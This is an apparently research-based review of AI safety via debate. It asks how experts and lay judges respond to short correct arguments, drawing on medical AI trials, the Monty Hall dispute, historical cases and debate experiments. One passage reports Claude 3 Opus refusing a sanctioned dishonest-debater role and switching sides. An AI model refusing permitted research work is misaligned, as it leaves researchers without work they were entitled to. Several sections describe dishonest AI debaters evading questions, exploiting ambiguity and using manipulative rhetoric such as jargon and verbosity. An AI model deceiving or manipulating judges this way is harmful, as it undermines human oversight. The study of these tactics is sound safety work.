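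Less experienced doctors may also gain more from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. The specialists may have resisted the advice or already known most of it. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) found no significant difference in benefit between intermediate and senior physicians, but with only 42 participants it could easily have missed one.

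Neither years of experience nor accuracy without the classifier reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from it in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. That makes sense, because deciding when to defer requires knowing how likely you are to be wrong. A record of calibration may therefore be more useful than seniority for choosing debate judges.

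Writing down an answer first might make an expert defend it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who gave their own first. But the overall scores were 3 points apart, which could be chance. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions from diagnostic software also helped more if doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses.

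Stubbornness may be only part of the explanation, because GPT-4 may have repeated some physicians' opinions back to them instead of correcting them. The physicians who committed first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. GPT-4 was told to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but in the transcripts its analysis seemed to shift toward them.

Judges who see an AI's answer first are also more likely to be misled when it is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to measure this effect. In debate experiments, researchers who want to measure a judge's initial opinion have to ask for it before the debate, as Michael and colleagues did, but asking might also make that opinion harder to change.

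### When the team does worse than the AI alone

The pattern in these trials also appears outside medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As summarized in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. They did worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that involved creating content. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but usually beat both when the people were better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall loss or gain.

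Experts who override most of an AI's wrong answers can still be less accurate than the AI alone, because they also reject some of its right ones. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of cases, and experts follow it at the rates Spitzer and colleagues found for step-by-step reasoning, 91% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Out of 100 cases, the experts accept about 82 of the AI's 90 right answers and override 7 of its 10 wrong ones. Even if they replace all 7 with the correct diagnosis, they are right on only 89% of cases. If the AI is right on 80% of cases, the experts can reach 87%, but they beat the AI only if they find the correct diagnosis in more than about half of the cases where they override a wrong answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

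As AI systems improve, overriding a correct answer therefore becomes the more harmful mistake, unless experts learn to override less often. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI help, and only rarely to a radiologist with it. This is workable for X-rays, because specialists can check a sample of the AI's answers. Scalable oversight is for questions where nobody has established how far to trust the AI, so the judge cannot leave the decision to it.

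Experts may give too little weight to AI answers because they distrust machines, or because they trust themselves too much. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied this by asking people for an estimate, giving them advice and letting them revise. Someone who first says 40, is told 60 and settles on 45 has given the advice a weight of 25%. Members of the public gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, and were less accurate as a result. They also discounted advice from people, which suggests that they did so mainly because they were confident in their own judgment.

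Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. If the stated source matters so little, whether judges are told that the debaters are AI systems probably won't much affect how they treat a correct argument.

### Differences between these trials and a debate

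Most of the doctors in these trials had no complete argument to check. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' trial saw only a probability. A doctor who disagrees with a probability can't tell from it whether the doctor or the AI is wrong, so discounting it is more understandable than discounting a three-sentence proof. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Short arguments should therefore reduce automation bias, but they also remove a reason to defer to an AI that is right.

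The doctors also had only one adviser, which was usually right except in the trials with planted errors, so they could do well by deferring to it without understanding why it was right. A debate judge hears from two AI systems that contradict each other, so trusting AI in general does not favor either side. Some of the radiologists who accepted GPT-4's correct diagnoses probably did so out of general trust, and an honest debater could not count on that. The radiologists overrode 9% of correct diagnoses, and the rate would likely be higher in a debate where the judge starts out confident in the wrong answer. However, an opponent who points out errors should make the judge less likely to accept a wrong answer.

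In many of these trials, experts decided which answer was correct. Agarwal and colleagues used the average view of five specialists because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and physicians graded the written cases in the trials by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues. If an AI system had been right about something the whole profession misunderstands, the graders would probably have marked it wrong. The trials can therefore show how doctors respond when better-informed colleagues would side with the AI, but not how they respond when all of those colleagues share their mistake.

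Doctors are also responsible for their patients and may know things the AI does not. Sánchez notes that they may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. The law therefore gives them reasons both to accept and to reject the AI's advice, and no patient's care depended on their answers in the simulated cases. Habits from practice could still make them reluctant to hand over a decision. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference, so rewarding accuracy may not be enough to change how experts treat an AI's answer.

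## Historical and recent cases of experts facing a short correct argument

The medical trials could not show what happens when a whole profession is wrong. Some examples of this are historical, and AI systems produced two more in 2026. The Monty Hall dispute is unusually well documented because the experts wrote down their objections.

### The letters to Marilyn vos Savant

Vos Savant answered the puzzle on September 9, 1990, in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. She wrote that the contestant should switch, gave the chances of winning as 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching, and added the version with a million doors. Chance's *Monty Hall and the 'Leibniz Illusion'* recounts that the biostatistician Steve Selvin had posed and solved the puzzle in The American Statistician in 1975. Several of his colleagues disputed the answer, so he sent the journal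 a formal proof, which ended the argument.

Parade had millions of readers, and the argument there lasted much longer. Later accounts usually mention 10,000 letters, 1,000 of them from people with doctorates. Both figures appear in a New York Times article by Tierney (1991), *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*. The 10,000 was vos Savant's own estimate of all the letters, most of which disagreed with her. Tierney put the number of critical letters signed by people with PhDs at close to 1,000. Behavioral Scientist's *Why You Should Always Switch* says these people were mainly in mathematics and statistics, but Tierney wrote only that many of the letters came on the letterheads of mathematics and science departments.

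Vos Savant also gave percentages, which Weiner reproduces in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*. Of the letters from the general public, 92% were against her answer, compared with 65% of those from universities. Academics therefore did better than other correspondents, though most were still wrong. We can't infer from these figures what share of all mathematicians would have rejected the answer, because readers who think a columnist has made a mistake are more likely to write in.

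Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor at George Mason University, argued that once one door is known to lose, neither of the others is more likely to win, so each has a probability of 1/2. This assumes that the two doors are equally likely, which was the point in dispute. *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy* (Posner, 1991) quotes from 11 of the critics' letters, and none of the extracts identifies a faulty step in vos Savant's argument. One writer recommended a standard textbook on probability, another asked how many irate mathematicians it would take to change her mind, and a third wrote that the country would be in serious trouble if all those PhDs were wrong.

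Vos Savant chose which letters to print and may have picked the rudest. Still, these writers reasoned like Kelly's Cebes when he rejects an argument for the soul's immortality because he thinks its conclusion is false. The number of writers who agreed was weak evidence that they were right, because they were probably all relying on the same intuition. The psychologist Ruma Falk, whom Chance quotes, called this intuition the uniformity belief, which holds that if two possibilities remain, they must be equally likely. Falk found that it came naturally to people with and without statistical training.

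The critics could have made the better objection that vos Savant never specified that the host had to open a door and offer a switch. Monty Hall noticed this when Tierney visited him in 1991. He began revealing the goat at once whenever Tierney picked a wrong door, and offered a switch only when Tierney had picked the car. Tierney lost eight rounds in a row. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, explain that the answer of 2/3 depends on unstated rules, and that even trained statisticians had trouble seeing this.

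The critics' answer is correct under some rules. The newspaper column The Straight Dope worked out that the odds are even if the host always opens a door when the contestant has picked the car, but only half the time when the contestant hasn't. An honest debater could not have settled the matter by citing the rules, because the published puzzle didn't include them. But vos Savant told Tierney that her academic critics had never raised this objection, and that she wouldn't have minded it because it would have shown that they understood the problem.

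### What changed the critics' minds

Vos Savant's second column listed every possible outcome in a table, and the replies became more sarcastic. In her third, she explained why people are tempted to answer 1/2. Someone who walks onto the stage after the host has opened a door, and picks one of the two closed doors at random, has a 1/2 chance of winning. The contestant can do better by using what the host's choice revealed. She also asked mathematics classes to play the game with cups, 200 times without switching and 200 times with switching.

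According to Chance, as many as 50,000 students took part in the experiments, nearly all of which showed that switching doubles the probability of winning. Chance describes this as the turning point. Many readers wrote that they had changed their minds, although a substantial minority had not. The column also contained a new explanation, which may have helped persuade them, but the converts quoted in Chance mention the experiment or a computer program.

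Hall first played 20 rounds with Tierney by the usual rules. Tierney won 4 cars in 10 rounds without switching and 8 in 10 with switching. These results are about 4.9 times as likely if switching wins two times in three as if it makes no difference. By Bayes' rule, they would have raised a judge's belief in the correct answer from 5% to only about 21%. If a class had played all 400 rounds and won 67 cars by staying and 133 by switching, the same ratio would have been about 4 billion, enough to convince a judge who started at one in a million. The students also had only to count cars, which leaves much less room for prior belief than deciding whether an argument is sound.

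Tierney reports that many of the academic critics eventually accepted the answer, but that most of them never wrote to say so. Sachs did, and by July 1991 he was calling the affair "an intense professional embarrassment." Embarrassment may have kept other experts quiet, so published retractions probably understate how many changed their minds.

Some people never accepted the answer. In 2008 the science writer Brian Hayes described the puzzle in American Scientist and reported a computer simulation that supported switching. Several readers objected, and Hayes replied in a second essay there the same year. One reader had listed eight possible outcomes and found that the contestant won in four of them, but had overlooked that the outcomes were not equally likely. Another dismissed the simulation and offered to write a program showing that the world is flat. People who play the game themselves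 have no reason to suspect a faulty or rigged program, but readers of Hayes's code could, and he conceded that publishing it might not help.

### How Paul Erdős came to accept the answer

Paul Erdős was one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century and an expert in probability. His friend Andrew Vazsonyi told him about the puzzle in 1995. According to Vazsonyi (1999), *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist*, Erdős replied that switching could not make a difference. Vazsonyi showed him a decision tree, a diagram of the possible choices and their results. Erdős was not convinced and wanted a straightforward explanation, which Vazsonyi did not have. An hour later Erdős returned, irritated, and asked again why he should switch.

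Vazsonyi then simulated 100,000 games on his computer. Erdős reluctantly accepted the answer, but complained that he still did not understand the reason. A few days later he called to say that the mathematician Ron Graham had explained it and that he now understood.

The simulation persuaded Erdős only that the answer was right, and he needed Graham's explanation to understand why. People who tell this story to show that only a computer could persuade him overlook Graham's part. Erdős had earlier rejected a decision tree, presented by someone who admitted that he could not explain the result in ordinary terms. Nobody knows whether Graham's explanation would have worked at the start. If it would have, a debater who can try several explanations has an advantage over a printed proof. The story depends on one witness, Vazsonyi, who published it after Erdős's death. His shorter version, *Erdos,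 Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, reports that the simulation convinced Erdős and doesn't mention any reluctance.

### Childbed fever and stomach ulcers

Two medical discoveries have become standard examples of experts rejecting a simple truth. In 1846, 11.4% of the mothers in the Vienna General Hospital maternity clinic where medical students trained died, mostly of childbed fever. In a second clinic, where midwives trained, 2.8% died. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the first clinic, concluded that the students were carrying something on their hands from the corpses they dissected. In May 1847 he had them start washing their hands in a chlorine solution. By 1848 the death rate was 1.27% in the first clinic and 1.33% in the second, according to the tables in his 1861 book.

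Historians describe a more complicated response to this evidence than the legend does, in which doctors rejected it because they could not bear to think that they had killed their patients. Several of Vienna's leading doctors supported Semmelweis, and two of them publicized his results. Sherwin Nuland, in *The Doctors' Plague* (2003), blames much of the rejection on Semmelweis himself, who took 14 years to publish a full account and then filled it with attacks on his critics. Semmelweis also wrongly insisted that decaying organic matter caused every case of the disease.

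Semmelweis made two claims. The first, that washing hands in chlorine saves lives, was short and correct. Any hospital could test it, but the test took months and childbed fever came in waves, so a hospital without a second clinic for comparison could not easily tell success from luck. The second, that childbed fever had a single cause, was false, and doctors who had seen cases that didn't fit it had good reason to object. Many of them rejected both claims. In a debate, the honest side could have defended the first claim without the second.

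The Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had a weaker argument when they proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1984 they reported in The Lancet that they had found curved bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including almost all of those with ulcers. But many patients without ulcers had the bacteria too, and the bacteria might have moved into tissue that was already damaged. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer, so doctors still had good reason to wait for better evidence.

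In 1988, Marshall and colleagues published a trial of antibiotics for ulcers. Ulcers returned within a year in 21% of the patients whose bacteria had been cleared and in 84% of those whose bacteria remained. Larger and better-controlled trials followed, and in 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers. Kimball Atwood, a doctor who examined the legend that the profession had rejected the idea, argued in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004) that it had taken the idea seriously from early on and accepted it about as fast as the evidence justified. The 1984 argument was short and turned out to be correct, but nobody could check it just by reading it.

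### Mathematics in 2026

A more recent case also involves Erdős. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős found grids in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points. He came to believe that no arrangement could do much better, and conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

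In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians outside OpenAI write that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. One of the nine, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, had thought about the problem a little but had never considered trying to disprove it. Another, Thomas Bloom, suspects that most people who worked on it were looking for a proof, partly because Erdős believed the conjecture so consistently.

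All nine nevertheless accepted the disproof. OpenAI had asked one of them, Daniel Litt, to check it, and he writes that he was soon convinced. Litt knew the algebraic number theory the proof uses but had little experience with the unit distance problem, so he could follow the argument and had no strong attachment to the conjecture. Gowers had believed the conjecture but lacked the background to assess the proof in detail. This suggests choosing debate judges who know the methods an argument uses and have no settled view of its conclusion.

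Some of the mathematicians also improved the proof. For example, Sawin noticed that one prime number could replace the many that the model had used. People who can simplify a proof have probably understood it, so their improvements are better evidence that it is correct than a reader's failure to find a mistake. Others soon joined in. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion of how large the exponent could be, which began the day after OpenAI's announcement.

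The experts' wrong prior had its effect earlier, by misdirecting their search. Litt suggests that mathematicians may have anchored on a false belief about the answer, much as the chess players kept looking at the squares that mattered to the solution they had already found. Gowers imagines giving an expert the hint "look for a counterexample." Choosing between that hint and "look for a proof" takes one bit, but he thinks the hint is more informative to someone who expects the conjecture to be true. For an expert who gives a counterexample a 5% chance, it would carry about 4.3 bits of information, since log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3.

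The proof takes a few pages and requires graduate-level mathematics. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem, was much easier to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed.

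On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his casual post on X. To check the counterexample, a reader confirms that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gave a few lines of code that do it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Others published independent checks on the day of the announcement.

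Over the decades, many people had announced proofs of this conjecture that turned out to contain errors, so mathematicians had good reason to distrust news about it. A casual post on social media would normally have deserved little attention. That record did not matter here because the check was so reliable. Readers also did not need to know why the map worked. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation, and they could account for only part of the map's form. Like Erdős after the simulation, mathematicians knew that the answer was right before they fully understood it.

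Claude, an AI system, was less ready to accept that a counterexample existed. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking it what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that nobody had found one and asked for a source. Cook had not shown it the map, so Claude was expressing an outdated belief, not rejecting a proof.

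### How long acceptance took

The cases differ in how easily someone could check the claim without relying on expert opinion. The times below are approximate because opinion within a profession changes gradually.

| Case | Available check | Time to general acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Compute the determinant and compare two points | About a day |
| Unit distance disproof | Read a proof of a few pages | Days |
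| Monty Hall in Parade | Play the game a few hundred times | Months, with some holdouts |
| Bacteria and ulcers | Treat patients and follow them for a year | About 10 years |
| Chlorine washing | Compare death rates over months | About 30 years |

Experts accepted the argument faster where the check was quicker and left less to interpretation. But there are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways. Doctors in the 1840s had no germ theory to explain why washing should work, while mathematicians in 2026 already knew that AI systems could produce good proofs. OpenAI also had outside experts check its disproof before announcing it. Monty Hall is the exception that matters most for debate, because many experts trusted the experiment more than the proof, even though a complete proof was available from the beginning and took less time to read than the experiment took to run.

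Developers need debate least where such checks exist, because they can run a program or verify a formal proof without asking a judge to choose between two advocates. Debate is meant for questions that nobody can settle so directly, such as whether a plan is safe, and it relies on narrowing the dispute. In the Monty Hall problem, the dispute narrows to whether the two closed doors must be equally likely, and the experts got that question wrong.

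### Why famous cases cannot give a failure rate

Experts also dismiss many simple arguments that are wrong, but people write about these less often than about dismissed arguments that turned out to be right. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposed methods for squaring the circle, a problem that had attracted amateurs for centuries. Every solution it refused to read was wrong, although Ferdinand von Lindemann didn't prove that no such method exists until 1882.

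Correct arguments that experts accept immediately are also easy to forget, because nothing dramatic happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts in some field receive 1,000 short arguments against the accepted view:

| | Experts reject | Experts accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arguments | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong arguments | 940 | 10 | 950 |

The experts reject 20% of the correct arguments, but only about 1% of their rejections are mistakes. The first figure matters to an honest debater, and the second to an expert deciding whether to reconsider a rejection. A historian who collects stories of people whose rejected arguments proved correct sees at most the 10 arguments in the top left corner and can't calculate either figure from them. Some of those 10 may also be missing, because a correct argument that experts reject and nobody revives looks like one they were right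 to reject.

The cases from 2026 have the opposite bias. AI companies announce results that outside experts have confirmed or can easily confirm, so a correct argument that experts rejected would be less likely to appear in the news. Quick acceptance of two famous results therefore doesn't show that experts usually accept correct arguments from AI systems.

To estimate fairly how often experts reject short correct arguments, researchers would have to choose the arguments before knowing how experts will respond to them. They could take a fixed set of problems that experts have already answered and find the ones where an AI system gives a different answer that turns out to be right. They could then show the AI's reasoning to the experts who made the errors and record their verdicts before telling them which answer was right.

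## Debate experiments with judges who have no settled view

In most debate experiments with human judges, the judges did not know the answer and had little reason to favor either side. These experiments provide a baseline for debates in which the judge starts out confident and wrong. The earliest ones went badly. In two larger ones, published in 2023 and 2024, debate clearly helped judges answer questions about stories they could not read.

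### Early debates about computer science and physics

Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal computer science debate about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve quickly. BPP contains those that an algorithm can solve quickly by making random choices, with a small chance of error. The debaters could point to part of a definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question.

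Irving and Askell wrote the first debate with very little input from the lay judge, so that the liar would not give anything away. The honest debater therefore never learned that the judge had misunderstood the question and didn't correct the mistake, which would have been easy. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

At OpenAI in 2019, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They took questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. At first the debaters exchanged free text, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates did not work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour and could question the debaters.

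Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions by pretending not to understand them or by asking questions of their own. They also did well when they controlled how to break down the problem, because each of their claims could be true while the overall approach was misleading. Barnes and colleagues therefore changed the rules so that each round examined one disputed claim from the round before, and the judge decided the debate on the last and narrowest claim.

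The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has not seen the later exchanges, so it cannot adjust its definitions to fit them. Cross-examination seemed to help, and the team moved on to obfuscated arguments.

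Barnes and colleagues gave up statistical comparisons to improve the rules faster, and their account describes failures without giving a success rate. Some judges presumably had intuitions about floating ice that may have been wrong, but the failures in the account come mostly from evasive debaters rather than stubborn judges.

### Adding arguments to a text the judge can read

Researchers at New York University next tried a simpler format with many more judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. Writers who had read a story produced a short argument for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, supported by one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with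 90 seconds to look at the story. They saw only the story on some questions, the story and the quotations on others, and the story, quotations and arguments on the rest.

The quotations made the workers more accurate, but the arguments did not. Accuracy was highest with quotations and no arguments. Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might not have helped because neither responded to the other.

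*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up in which hired writers rebutted the original arguments. Sixteen judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. With arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they had only the story and quotations. These differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

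These judges could look for the answer themselves, so the experiments measured what arguments add for someone who already has the evidence. An expert judging the Monty Hall debate is in a similar position, since they know the rules and need no further facts. However, these judges were short of time, and their questions often depended on interpreting a story, which is very different from checking a proof.

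### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues let judges see only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from NYU's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions came from a difficult part of QuALITY, where most readers given 45 seconds with the story had chosen a wrong answer, but all readers with unlimited time had chosen the right one. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. By the end of a debate, the judge had seen an average of 3.5% of the story.

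*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question but replaced the human debaters with AI models. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each debate lasted three rounds. The 21 human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and did much better after a debate.

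Human judges in the two studies were right this often:

| Study | Debaters and consultants | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 speeches | 88% | 78% |

Debate had no advantage with GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 was bad at lying. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant defending the wrong answer, it fooled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges did worse when GPT-4 defended the right answer, and were right only 74% of the time. A debate opponent is most useful when the other side can lie well, so experiments with poor liars tend to understate what debate adds.

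Unlike Irving and Askell, Khan and colleagues found no benefit from letting judges question the debaters; judges were just as accurate when they only read a finished debate. But a judge who knows nothing about a story has few misconceptions to correct. Questions may matter more when the judge starts with a wrong belief, because they can show the honest debater what that belief is.

Both studies relied on quotations that the judge could trust. Without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. In their tests with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could quote but not argue. Parrish and colleagues' judges also did best with quotations alone. Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore come from having two opponents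 select the evidence, rather than their reasoning about it. In the Monty Hall debate, the judge has only the debaters' reasoning to assess, because there is no evidence to select.

### How undecided judges go wrong

Michael and colleagues read the 24 or so debates that the judge got wrong and labeled the causes, often giving a debate more than one. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held.

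In about 6% of all 154 debates, judges therefore reached a wrong verdict partly because they missed a clear argument. The rate at which judges reject clear arguments is unknown, because nobody counted how many debates contained one. Still, the 6% figure suggests that undecided judges seldom decide against the honest side for this reason. The seven debates in which the judge had a false intuition are closer to the case of a mistaken expert, although those intuitions were weak enough that the judges started near 50%.

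Judges were also too sure of some of their mistakes. Those who finished at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors heavily, debate judges averaged −0.89 after a small deduction for each extra round, compared with −1 for someone who said 50% and stopped immediately. Khan and colleagues' judges were more cautious and tended to be right more often than their confidence implied. When the researchers discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts from the finished debates remained, and 94% of those were right.

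### Rhetorical tricks

An undecided judge can also respond to how a debater argues. Liu and colleagues, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this in October 2026 with 68 debates based on four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use all the facts in the story but could not make any up. Each gave one speech to describe the scene, one to make the accusation and one to rebut the other side.

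Four of the debates, one per story, had no manipulation. In each of the other 64, the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a particular bias. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. 369 people recruited online each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they identified the culprit.

| Manipulation | Change to the speeches | Shift toward the manipulated side |
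|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rearranged facts the judge had already heard, to exploit first impressions | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Added faulty reasoning, such as false dilemmas | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Made the speeches longer and added another supporting reason | 11.1 points |

Together, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, and the study found no evidence that some worked better than others. The longer speeches gave the judge an extra reason, so a judge who moved toward them was not necessarily making a mistake.

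The researchers first tested each manipulated debate on six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away; otherwise, they generated another version. Jargon or padding that hadn't been selected this way would probably have a smaller effect on people. But training a debater also selects for whatever works on the judge, so these debates may be a reasonable guide to what a trained debater would produce.

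The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the original version. The experiment therefore shows that rhetoric can influence undecided judges, but it doesn't test whether an opponent could undo the effect by pointing out the trick.

Some evidence suggests that pointing out which side was manipulated would help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may more easily see bias in a side they have just rejected.

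Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. If the two groups were about the same size, the judges were right about 52% of the time overall, hardly better than guessing. The researchers had picked as the innocent suspect the one whom readers of the story most suspected, which made the wrong answer tempting.

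Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. This fits the importance of quotations in the earlier experiments, although more careful participants may also have been more likely to mention physical evidence. The researchers left out confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone, but it is the bias that matters most for a confident expert.

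### Judges who cannot program

A hidden story gives debaters more information than the judge has, but future AI systems may also understand things that the judge could not work out even with the same information. A group at NYU tried to test debate with this second kind of gap by asking people who could not program to judge questions about computer code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. The judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. They could search the web.

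Judges were right in 8 of the 10 debates in each pilot. In consultancies, they were right 10 times out of 10 in the first pilot and 9 out of 10 in the second. The group concluded that the test was invalid, not that debate had failed. If people who cannot program can spot nearly every dishonest consultant, the AI is not exploiting its greater knowledge, so the experiment does not show what would happen if it did.

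The models were the main obstacle. In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo defended one wrong output by claiming that the function treated its input as metaphorically meeting a condition. In the second pilot, Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the honest debater also made more mistakes on them. Newer models are much better at programming, but a model trained to be honest may still be a poor stand-in for a dishonest debater. In later work, Elasky and colleagues used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones.

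Even a successful version of the experiment would have tested judges who lacked knowledge rather than judges who held wrong beliefs. One function in the first pilot looks like the standard method for writing a number in another base, which would turn 8 into 22 in base 3. But the function subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it, so it returns 222. An experienced programmer might mistake it for the standard method and confidently answer 22, while a judge who cannot program would not expect any particular answer. Researchers could use functions like this to study mistaken experts, because programmers can follow the three steps to the right answer and a computer can confirm it.

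### Why a confident judge is harder to persuade

Michael and colleagues' judges began with a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. They did not know the story and held no false beliefs about it. Because the stories were fictional, almost nothing the judges had learned elsewhere could conflict with the quotations. A judge who had read an altered version of the story and believed it was the original would be more like the mistaken expert. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test debate with judges who already had strong views.

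Any net evidence for the right answer is enough to persuade a judge who starts at 50%, but a judge who starts at 5% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 19. The experiments show roughly how far debate fell short of that. A verdict from judges who are right 84% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 84/16, or 5.25. If an expert who gave the true answer a 5% chance learned only that such a judge had chosen it, the expert should move to about 22%. With the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues reported, the expert should move to about 28%. The undecided judges would have to be right more than 95% of the time for their verdict alone to justify changing the expert's mind.

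An expert who reads the debate could change their view further, especially if it contains a proof, but a wrong belief could also distort how they read it. Carro and colleagues argue that researchers have to account for what judges believed beforehand to isolate the debate's effect.

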